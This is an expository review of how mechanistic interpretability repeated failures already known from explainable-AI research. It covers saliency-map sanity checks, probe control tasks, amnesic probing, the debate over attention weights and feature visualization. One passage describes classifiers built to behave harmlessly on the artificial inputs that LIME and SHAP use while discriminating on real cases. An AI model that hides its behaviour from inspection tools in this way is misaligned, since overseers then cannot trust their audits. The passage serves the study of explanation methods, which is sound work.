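# How mechanistic interpretability repeated failures already documented in explainable AI

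## Two research literatures and what counts as a rediscovery

The engineers who train a neural network specify how it learns from data, but not what it learns. Two bodies of interpretability research try to find out what a trained network has learned and why it produces its outputs. Explainable AI (XAI) offers methods for explaining the behaviour of trained models, often one decision at a time. Mechanistic interpretability (MI), whose community formed after 2020, tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside the network. Some of the best-known errors in MI look much like errors that XAI researchers had already documented, and researchers from the older field have complained of reinvention.

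Two results published seven years apart show the resemblance. The first tested saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input, usually an image, that a method identifies as responsible for a network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took image classifiers and replaced their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random numbers. They started at the output end and worked down, recomputing the maps at each stage. This erased what the networks had learned, but maps from two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, did not change.

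*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of check on a tool from MI, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal numbers as a sum of a few items, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. A second language model describes each latent, and the auto-interpretability score measures how well that description predicts when the latent is active. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on trained transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models) and on transformers with random weights. In many settings the scores were similar.

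### What an explanation of a network claims

A network consists of layers of units, also called neurons. On each input, every unit outputs a number called its activation, and the activations of one layer form a vector h in a space with one dimension per unit. A direction is a line in that space, and a subspace is a space of a few dimensions inside it. Researchers measure how strongly a direction is present on an input by computing the dot product v · h, where v is a vector of length one along that direction. A single neuron is the simplest direction, where v has a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else.

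Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they are strongly active for several unrelated things, so MI researchers work with directions instead of single neurons. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a feature as a direction in the space of activations, and a circuit as the smallest subgraph of the network's neurons and weighted connections that performs a given task. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) uses a more demanding definition, which requires the subgraph to implement a recognizable algorithm, such as copying. The difference matters because a researcher can find a set of components that suffices for a task without knowing what algorithm they carry out.

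Researchers make different claims about a network depending on the method they use to explain it. Someone who presents a saliency map claims that certain pixels or words mattered for an output. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations. If it succeeds, researchers can claim that the layer carries that information, but not that the network uses it. Describing a neuron or a latent amounts to claiming that it is active on inputs of a certain kind. The evidence may be the inputs that excite it most, or a feature visualization, an image synthesized to excite it strongly. Someone who presents a circuit claims that certain components produce a behaviour. The usual evidence is activation patching, in which researchers replace part of the network's activations on one input with those from another and see whether the output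 changes.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, order these methods from correlational to causal evidence. They caution that changing a behaviour through an intervention supports a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) notes that "explanation" in XAI also often refers to a separate, simpler model that imitates most of the original's behaviour, or to estimates of how much each variable matters.

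Any of these explanations can convince a reader and still be wrong about the network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output. They worry about a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

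Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words in the text, choosing random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions with the system, although none of the highlighted words reflected how the model worked. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility and should play no part in tests of faithfulness. Anyone who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They add that nobody can obtain correct explanations to grade against. That is true of real networks, but researchers can build a known answer into synthetic data, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* does (its title echoes the 2018 paper on saliency).

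So researchers use indirect tests, which Jacovi and Goldberg trace to three assumptions. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reach them by the same process. The weight-randomization check follows from this assumption. A network with random weights makes different predictions from the trained network, so it must work differently. An explanation that comes out the same for both therefore cannot be an accurate account of both. But a coarse enough explanation might be true of two quite different networks. Adebayo and colleagues claim only that a method that fails the check is no use for tasks that depend on the model, such as debugging it.

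The other assumptions lead to other tests. If a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs only when its reasoning is similar, then the explanations for those outputs should also be similar. If some parts of an input matter more than others, and each contributes independently, then erasing the parts that an explanation marks as important should change the output. Jacovi and Goldberg report that others rely on this last assumption, but they do not endorse it.

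None of these tests is decisive, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because results can vary with the proxy, task and model. Jacovi and Goldberg expected strict faithfulness to remain unattainable and called for judging it by degree, so that a method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which examines a newer MI tool that describes activations in prose, adopts the idea of degrees but requires at minimum that a check be able to count against the explanation. An interpretability illusion is an explanation that looks valid but does not reflect what the network computes.

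### The two literatures

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use "XAI" for all efforts to uncover the reasoning and behaviour of AI systems, and they treat MI as one branch of it. That usage is reasonable, but this report needs to compare the two, so here XAI means research on explaining trained models outside the self-described mechanistic community. It includes saliency maps and other attribution methods, which score the parts of an input. It also includes probing studies of language models and studies of attention maps, which show how heavily a transformer weights each word while it processes another. Many of the researchers who did those language studies considered their field natural language processing (NLP) and published at its conferences. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database and found two works on "explainable artificial intelligence" from 2017 and 22 from 2018, with rapid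 growth afterwards. Works on "interpretable machine learning" rose from 4 in 2014 to 960 in 2024.

MI researchers want to know how a network turns an input into an output, step by step, and not only which inputs mattered. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic defined the work by comparing it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review that Apollo Research compiled from the views of its many authors, gives the aim as understanding the mechanisms that underlie networks' capabilities, to achieve concrete scientific and engineering goals. The characteristic tools are circuits, activation patching and SAEs. The same database search turned up only 23 publications on mechanistic interpretability and machine learning for 2024, but that figure is a poor measure of the field's size because, as Kowalska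 and Kwaśnicka point out, MI researchers put much of their work on blogs and forums, which such databases do not index.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

The boundary between the literatures depends on what "mechanistic" means. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four meanings that researchers give the word, two about methods and two about people.

| Meaning | What counts as mechanistic interpretability | Effect on a comparison with XAI |
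|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, between input and output | Leaves out descriptive work on activations, including some by MI researchers |
| Broad technical | Any research on a model's internals, its activations or its weights | Takes in probing and attention studies from before the MI community existed |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the MI community | Sorts papers by who wrote them, whatever the method |
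| Broad cultural | Any AI interpretability research, above all on language models | Leaves no second literature to compare |

The current technical definition in Barez and colleagues is close to the narrow technical one. It requires an analysis to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims through interventions. An ordinary probe qualifies only once researchers use the direction it finds to intervene on the model. Of the four definitions, this is the most useful for judging a single method. But it is the wrong one for asking whether one community repeated another's errors, because it would put the same person's papers in different fields depending on the experiment.

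From here on, "mechanistic interpretability" (MI) has its narrow cultural meaning: the community that formed after 2020 to reverse-engineer networks, and its work. Saphra and Wiegreffe apply this meaning by looking at a paper's lead authors. They count the paper as MI if those authors entered the field through the MI community or the associated AI alignment community, and as NLP interpretability if the authors have close ties to the interpretability researchers who meet at the main NLP conferences.

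Some cases are hard to classify under this rule. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention a popular 2022 guide by the MI researcher Neel Nanda that counts activation patching as MI but not the paper it credits for the technique, which is about editing facts in language models. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, other researchers had applied the technique to neural networks two years before that paper. People also move between communities, and many NLP researchers have since adopted the MI label. Any judgment about repetition is weaker when it depends on how a paper is classified.

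In a paper at BlackboxNLP, the NLP field's own interpretability workshop, Saphra and Wiegreffe write that current research often reinvents the older community's methods, rediscovers its findings and repeats its debates. Reusing an old method under a new name may waste effort but need not produce a false result, whereas repeating a known error usually produces one.

### A test for repetition

Three questions decide whether a failure in MI repeats one from XAI.

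1. Had someone already published the failure? The date that counts is the first public appearance, on a blog as much as in a journal, because MI researchers shared most of their work on blogs and forums until mid-2023. A general warning that explanations can mislead is not enough. The earlier work must show a method failing in the way at issue.
2. Is it the same failure, with the same cause and the same remedy, or only a similar one?
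3. Did the later authors know the earlier work and cite it?

It is hard to decide whether two failures are the same, since failures with different causes can look identical. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to respond. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment with some success. The correlations have the same cause as the salmon result, and the standard statistical correction removes them. The probe succeeded because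 a random network's activations still contain information about the sentence, and the mistake is to conclude that the network computes sentiment. Researchers can catch that mistake with a randomized baseline, which means running the same analysis on a network, or with a tool, whose learned weights they have replaced with random ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts failures into four kinds that need different remedies. Estimation error, such as noise or a missing correction, can be fixed with ordinary statistical practice. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted type fits the network badly. A mismatch between what researchers measured and what they claim, as with the probe, often shows up in a comparison with a randomized baseline. The fourth kind is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Researchers can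 restrict the types of explanation they allow if the data leave too much open, but they need more targeted interventions if the network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour on their own.

Whether two failures count as the same depends on how specifically their cause is described. The same paper treats non-identifiability as the issue underlying many of the others, and at that level of generality nearly every failure in interpretability is the same, whereas in enough detail no two match, because saliency maps and SAEs are different methods. The workable level of detail is the one at which the cause determines the remedy.

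Even so, the two results at the start are a borderline case of rediscovery. Guided BackProp gave the same explanation for a trained network and a randomized one, but the SAEs gave different ones. Latents from random transformers tended to be active on one or a few particular tokens (words or pieces of words), while latents from trained transformers became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The SAEs' score barely changed, so the insensitivity was in the measure of quality and not in the explanations themselves. Heap and colleagues recommend routine randomized baselines, as the saliency work would suggest, but also measures of how abstract a latent is.

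A citation shows that authors had at least come across the earlier work, and Heap and colleagues cite the 2018 paper as a source for their check. A missing citation is much weaker evidence that authors didn't know of the work, since people leave out things they know, and a forum post may have few references of any kind.

Each case falls into one of three grades, depending on the answers. A failure is an *independent rediscovery* if someone had already published it with the same cause and remedy, and nothing indicates that the later authors knew. It is a *late adoption of a known test* if the cause and remedy match and the later authors took the check from the older literature and credited it. We measure lateness from when MI researchers began to rely on a tool, not from the date of the older paper, since nobody could test SAEs on language models before anyone had trained them. A failure is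 a *new failure with a family resemblance* if the symptom looks familiar but the cause or the remedy differs, whether or not the later paper cites the older work.

The grades do not rank fault. Better reading would have prevented an independent rediscovery and sped up a late adoption, but researchers who knew the whole XAI literature could still have run into a new failure with a family resemblance. When a case shares part of its cause with a precedent, it counts as the same failure if the older check would have exposed the error without modification.

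## 2016–2021: Failures on record for saliency maps, probes and attention maps

By 2021, researchers outside the MI community had documented four ways in which an explanation of a trained network can mislead. Some saliency maps looked the same whatever the network had learned. Some attributions changed when the network's output had not. Probes found information that networks did not need. Researchers could also replace a network's attention weights with very different ones and get the same prediction. In each case, researchers demonstrated the problem with an experiment and proposed a remedy. Later work found flaws in several of the remedies, so the older literature offered MI researchers useful tests but no finished method.

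### Saliency maps that barely depend on the model

Most saliency methods start from the gradient. If S(x) is the score that an image classifier gives to a class such as "bird", the gradient ∂S/∂x measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Raw gradients make noisy pictures, so researchers developed several variants.

- Gradient ⊙ input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
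- Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image, usually all zeros, to the real one, and multiplies the sum by the difference between the two images.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps for several noisy copies of the image.
- Guided BackProp sets negative gradients to zero on the way back from the output to the image.
- GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer (the last layer that still keeps track of position in the image), which gives a coarse map. Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from Guided BackProp to get finer detail.

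People often chose among these methods by how good the maps looked. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that do not rely on looks. One, the weight-randomization test, checks how much a map changes when the network's trained weights are replaced with random ones. The cascading version randomizes the layers cumulatively, starting from the output end, and took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. Another version randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others alone. After each step, they measured how similar the new map was to the original, partly by the rank correlation between the two sets of pixel scores, with and without their plus and minus signs.

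The plain gradient and GradCAM passed, because their maps changed as the weights were randomized. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed on every architecture and dataset tested. Integrated gradients and gradient ⊙ input gave mixed results. The correlation between their original and new signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the maps remained similar when signs were ignored, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. This is probably because both methods multiply gradients by the image, so the product still looks like the image even if the gradient is random noise.

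In the label-randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network on them until it got more than 95% of those images right. The network had memorized its training set and did no better than guessing on new images. Its gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels. The Guided BackProp map differed somewhat, but it still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. The digit also remained clearly visible in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient ⊙ input, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake these for legitimate explanations.

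"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) found that some saliency maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture and involves no trained model. A simple network with a single 3×3 filter shows how this can happen. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which units around that pixel are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform region and differs at an edge, so even a random filter will produce a map with visible edges. Edges tend to outline the object, so a person who sees the map is likely to conclude that the network relied on the object.

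Adebayo and colleagues proposed running both tests before using a method. They acknowledged that a map that ignores the weights might still reflect the architecture, which also affects what a network computes.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that a method can fail the test on one set of images and pass it on another. Its experiments used images with more than one object. For instance, one network learned to name the digit in an image, and another learned to name the shape beside it. On these tasks, both the plain gradient and Guided BackProp highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Guided BackProp therefore passed, which refutes the general claim that it ignores the model. This does not help someone who applies the method to ordinary photographs, where it had failed the original test.

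Researchers have kept using the weight-randomization test regardless. From 2023 they adapted it to sparse autoencoders. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses it to check the saliency maps of a new image classifier, and the maps changed considerably when the weights were randomized.

### Explanations that change while the output stays the same

A saliency map can also fail by changing when nothing relevant has changed. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to the input data, a common preprocessing step, in a way that had no effect on the model. Numerous methods then gave misleading attributions. A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose the output is w · x + b. Adding a constant c to every input and subtracting w · c from b leaves every output and the gradient, w, unchanged. But gradient ⊙ input changes from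 w ⊙ x to w ⊙ (x + c), so the map depends on an arbitrary choice about where zero lies. They proposed that every saliency method should satisfy *input invariance*, meaning that a transformation of the input should affect the explanation only as far as it affects the model.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that an attacker could manipulate the explanations that saliency methods produce. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, turned a saliency map into any target picture they chose. They changed the input so slightly that a viewer could hardly see it, and the network's probabilities for all classes stayed approximately the same. They attributed this to the curvature of the network's output as a function of its input. A gradient is the slope of that function, and where the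 function is strongly curved, two nearby inputs can have almost the same output but very different gradients. They also derived a limit on how far anyone can manipulate a map, which grows with the curvature and with the distance between the original input and the altered one.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, altered the model instead of the input. LIME and SHAP are two popular black-box attribution methods. They estimate how much each feature matters by varying the input and recording how the output responds. Many of the varied inputs do not resemble any real case, so Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated on real cases but followed a harmless rule on inputs that looked artificial. One of their datasets was COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants. They counted how often LIME or SHAP ranked each feature in the top three. *SHLIME*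 (2025), which looks for a defence, reproduces their graphs of the biased classifier fooling both methods.

In each of these results, the explanation does not match the model's behaviour, but the causes and remedies differ. Requiring input invariance would rule out methods that depend on an arbitrary zero point, but it would not help against a classifier that can recognize artificial test inputs. To count as an XAI precedent for a later failure in MI, one of these papers therefore has to document a failure with the same cause, not just show that explanations are fragile.

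### Deleting inputs and the training distribution

Slack and colleagues relied on the difference between real inputs and the artificial ones that explanation methods create. The same difference undermines the erasure tests that researchers use to evaluate saliency maps, in which they delete the highest-scoring pixels and measure how much the network's accuracy falls. A network trained on whole photographs may fail on one with a third of its pixels blanked out because the picture is unlike anything in its training data, whether or not the missing pixels mattered. This off-distribution objection applies to every test based on erasure.

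Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a procedure known as ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They rank the pixels by their scores, delete a given share from the top of the ranking in both the training and test images, and train a new network on the altered training images. They repeat this five times for each method and level of deletion. Because the new network has seen altered images in training, a fall in its accuracy should reflect lost information. They checked this on artificial data where they knew which inputs carried information. With retraining, accuracy held steady until the procedure had deleted 75% of all inputs and reached the informative ones, whereas without retraining it declined earlier.

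*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that some maps do badly under ROAR. Deleting 70% of the pixels from images in CIFAR10, a dataset of small images, in the order given by integrated gradients or Guided BackProp left a retrained network as accurate as before.

Retraining takes a lot of computation and produces a different network from the one whose explanation is under test. Suppose the original network recognizes a bird by its beak, though the feathers would have worked just as well. A map that marks the beak is then correct, but once the beak is removed, the new network can learn to use the feathers, and its accuracy will not fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem: if several inputs are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. ROAR therefore measures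 whether the deleted pixels carried information that the remaining ones lack, which can differ from whether the original network relied on them.

ROAR also seems to favour blurry maps. In the CIFAR10 experiment, GradCAM ranked slightly ahead of a newer method, but smoothing the newer method's maps made its result similar to GradCAM's. By the time *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reported a persistent bias towards blurry maps, many researchers had adopted the benchmark.

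The off-distribution objection applies to any intervention that puts a network into a state it does not reach on real inputs, including interventions on its activations. Retraining does little to address the objection in the case of activations, because researchers who intervene on them want to know about the network they already have.

### Probes that find information the network does not use

Probes became popular in NLP from about 2016, and researchers took a probe's high accuracy as a sign that the model represents the property being probed. But the probe may have learned the property from its own training data, and even if the model does represent the property, it may not use it.

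Zhang and Bowman reported in 2018 that probes predicted parts of speech almost as accurately from an untrained network as from a trained one. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reported a similar result for ELMo, a language model then in wide use. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer labelled the part of speech correctly for 96.6% of words. The same kind of probe got 96.3% from an untrained network that took ELMo's basic word vectors as input and added nothing learned about context. A probe could identify the word from either set of vectors, and could often have memorized that word's usual part of speech.

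Hewitt and Liang devised *control tasks* to measure how much a probe can do by memorizing. Part-of-speech tagging uses 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of these 45 tags at random, with the same frequencies as the real tags, and used that tag wherever the word occurred. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, it was an adverb in every sentence. These labels have no linguistic content, and the only way to predict them is to identify the word and remember its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is then the difference between its two accuracies:

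selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

Two probes trained on ELMo's first layer predicted parts of speech almost equally well, with 97.2% accuracy for a linear probe and 97.3% for one with a hidden layer of 1,000 units. On random labels, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the other 92.8%, so their selectivity, the gap between real and random accuracy, was 26.0 and 4.5 points respectively. The second probe can learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its success is poor evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding which other word in the sentence each word depends on, the same type of probe did slightly better on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

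They recommended choosing probes with high selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, the most common way of restraining a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity. Selectivity also changed the comparison with the untrained network. The linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, which suggests that the probe relied less on word identity in the trained network and had to use something ELMo had learned.

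The papers that introduced the control task and the label-randomization test for saliency maps both cite a 2017 study by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, which showed that neural networks can fit completely random labels. For the saliency test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of individual images. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned a random label to each word, so that a probe could learn the task only by memorizing the labels word by word.

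*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. Its own probe scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective of the probes compared, although a different check in the same paper had suggested the opposite. If the probe alone were responsible, it should be able to learn the control task from any representation. The activations carry word identity, which is most of what the control task requires, so they are partly responsible. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that has to memorize a lot needs a longer message, so there is no need to tune the probe until it is selective.

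Researchers still use the control task despite these objections. Barez and colleagues present it as a baseline for probes, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a variant that shuffles the labels across whole sequences. On a parity task, where guessing gives 50%, its control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while its real probes were almost always right.

Even a perfectly selective probe might recover a property that the network does not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode properties that they have no reason to use. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. One experiment used only the 69,652 training pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help a network sort them. Probes still recovered tense from one of the networks with 82.8%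 accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They reached 82.9% on a network trained on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses. The probe had not memorized which words go with which tense, because the words that signalled tense in its test set did not occur in its training set.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings the networks started from, which are vectors for individual words that another model had already learned. When Ravichander and colleagues started one network from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That was still better than guessing, and it was again about the same whether or not the training pairs varied in tense. In a final experiment, the task was to say whether two strings of the letters a, b and c began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at random into half of the strings, where it didn't affect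 the answer. A probe could still tell whether a string contained a c, with accuracy well above chance.

They concluded that probe accuracy should not be used to infer what information a model relies on. Their networks were older and simpler than transformers, but they argued that the conclusion still holds, because a single case in which a network encodes a property without needing it is enough to invalidate the inference.

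#### Removing the information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) replied with a causal test in *Amnesic Probing*. If a model uses a property, removing that property from its activations should make the model worse at its task. They train a linear probe to predict the property, then project the activations to remove the directions the probe relied on. They repeat this with a new probe on what remains until a probe can do no better than always guessing the most common answer. They then put the final activations back into the model, which finishes its computation from there.

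They applied this to BERT and measured how often it predicted the right word. Removing part of speech (in a version with 12 categories) took 264 directions over 22 rounds, and accuracy fell from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing 264 random directions lowered accuracy only to 89.7%, so most of the harm came from the particular directions the probes had found. When they supplied the correct part of speech alongside the damaged activations and retrained the later layers, accuracy recovered.

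A probe detected the beginnings of phrases in BERT with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing this information did not harm word prediction, where accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. BERT encodes phrase boundaries at that point in the network but does not use them there to predict words. Across the six properties studied, how well a probe could detect a property did not correlate with how much removing it affected word prediction.

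The random-direction control also shows where the method stops working. Removing grammatical dependencies meant removing 738 of the 768 directions in each of BERT's activation vectors. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, compared with 12.3% after removing 738 random directions. Elazar and colleagues count dependencies among the properties that matter to BERT, but this experiment left almost nothing of the activations to compare. When they repeated it with the target words hidden, as they are in most of BERT's training, accuracy was 4.67% in both cases, which by their own rule is no evidence that BERT uses dependencies.

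The procedure also removes only what a linear probe can detect. It may take out other properties that occur with the intended one, which is why Elazar and colleagues needed the check with the correct labels. A test that stops too soon can miss the property altogether. *Refit the Probe* rejects the removal of a single direction as a test of whether a model needs the information. Elazar and colleagues avoided this problem by training a new probe after every removal.

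### Attention weights as explanations

An attention map seems to need no extra method, because the network already computes the weights. The text classifiers discussed here compute a vector hᵢ and a positive weight αᵢ for each word, with the weights summing to one. The network makes its prediction from the weighted sum Σ αᵢhᵢ. Colouring each word by its weight gives a picture of what the network apparently attended to, and many NLP papers printed such pictures as explanations.

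*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, and whether the prediction would change if the network had attended to other words. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarizes the answer to both questions as largely no. The weights did not correlate consistently with gradients or with the effect of leaving out one word at a time. To answer the second question, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of trained networks, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction nearly unchanged. They found such weights easily across many datasets. For one film review that praised the actors' performances, the altered weights put all the attention on a single arbitrary word, and the network was still almost certain that the review was positive.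 Jain and Wallace argued that the original weights can hardly be the reason for a prediction if completely different weights would have led to the same one.

Later the same year Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but disputed the second. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text, in a network that had learned to compute them together with everything else, so no model had produced the altered weights. This resembles the off-distribution objection to deleting pixels, because the experiment put the network in a condition its training would not produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that an average film review in their data has 179 words and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights add up to the same answer, and finding a second explanation does not make the first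 one false.

They ran four tests, scoring classification by F1, a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1:

- They trained networks with equal weights on every word. On a news dataset this gave 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention, so there was little for attention to explain. On records of diabetes patients equal weights did worse, at 0.706 against 0.775.
- They trained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. For some patient records it varied so much that the altered weights of Jain and Wallace looked less remarkable.
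- They trained a complete second network to make the same predictions as the first while attending as differently as possible. On film reviews it matched the original, at 0.906 against 0.902, although its attention was far from the original's. Its weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had set by hand.
- They gave fixed weights to a simpler model that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from such a second network.

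The last test is the best evidence that learned attention weights mean something, because a different model with no access to context does better with them than without them. The adversarial weights had mixed results in this simpler model. They did worse than equal weights on film reviews. On the diabetes records they scored 0.503, above equal weights at 0.404 but well below the original network's weights at 0.753. On a set of anemia records they worked as well as the original weights, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed to the dataset's make-up.

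Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that their third test also confirmed Jain and Wallace's main point. A network can learn to make the same predictions with quite different attention, so nobody should take an attention map as the one faithful account of a decision. Whether it can serve as a plausible account is a separate question, and Wiegreffe and Pinter thought that earlier work with that aim remained valid. The two teams disagreed largely over whether an explanation has to be the only possible one.

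Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only LSTMs, an older type of language network, and only on tasks with two possible answers. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the debate over whether attention explains a network's decisions had argued mainly from experiments, and cites later work in which the answer depended on the task. Serrano and Smith deleted words in order of importance and recorded how soon the decision flipped. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports their finding that attention multiplied by its gradient predicted a word's importance better than attention alone.

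Interpreting attention weights cautiously became common practice. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examines why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to, warns that attention weights indicate where information is routed but do not directly show that the model uses it. In that study, the share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed.

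The table lists each failure with the year in which the test first appeared.

| Failure | Year | Test that exposed it | Remedy proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map does not depend on what the network learned | 2018 | Randomize the weights or the training labels and recompute the map (Adebayo and colleagues) | Do not use a method that fails for tasks that depend on the model |
| Saliency map changes although the model's behaviour does not | 2017 | Shift all inputs by a constant (Kindermans and colleagues) | Require input invariance |
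| Deleting inputs takes the network outside its training distribution | 2018 | Delete inputs with and without retraining (Hooker and colleagues) | Retrain after deleting |
| Probe learns the task itself | 2019 | Control task with a random label for each word (Hewitt and Liang) | Report selectivity and prefer selective probes |
| Network encodes a property without using it | 2020 | Hold the property constant in training, then probe for it (Ravichander and colleagues) | Remove the property and compare with removing random directions (Elazar and colleagues) |
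| Different attention weights give the same prediction | 2019 | Replace the weights and compare predictions (Jain and Wallace) | Compare with equal weights, other random starting points and a fully trained adversary (Wiegreffe and Pinter) |

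## 2017–2024: Overclaiming from pictures of what a neuron detects

While XAI researchers were testing saliency maps, which explain single decisions, a small group at Google was refining feature visualizations, pictures meant to show what a neuron responds to in general. Two members of the group later helped start the research on circuits from which the MI community grew, and their early claims rested partly on these pictures. Some of their critics were working at almost the same time, so it is less obvious here than in later cases that anyone repeated a known mistake.

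### Making the picture

Erhan and colleagues introduced the basic idea in 2009. The version that later studies tested comes from Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill. It starts with an image x made of random noise. If a(x) is the activation of the chosen neuron, a computer changes the image slightly in the direction of the gradient ∂a/∂x, which raises the activation, and repeats this many times:

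x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

This is gradient ascent with step size η. The network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes, the reverse of training. In image classifiers, researchers usually treat a channel as one unit. A channel is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions in the image.

Gradient ascent alone gives an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that strongly excite the neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought these patterns were closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misread them. Researchers therefore add a regularizer, a constraint that favours some images over others. If it is a penalty R(x), the computer maximizes a(x) − λR(x), where λ sets the penalty's strength. There are three main kinds of regularizer.

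- Frequency penalization discourages large differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at every step. It removes noise, but it also discourages real edges.
- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up.
- A learned prior is a second model, trained on real images, that keeps the picture realistic. The results look most like photographs, but it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior.

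Most of the 2017 pictures took 2,560 steps. At each step the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. It also worked on the image in a form that removes the usual correlations between nearby pixels and between colours, which gave much better-looking pictures. The three researchers could not tell whether this form only sped up the search or also favoured certain images.

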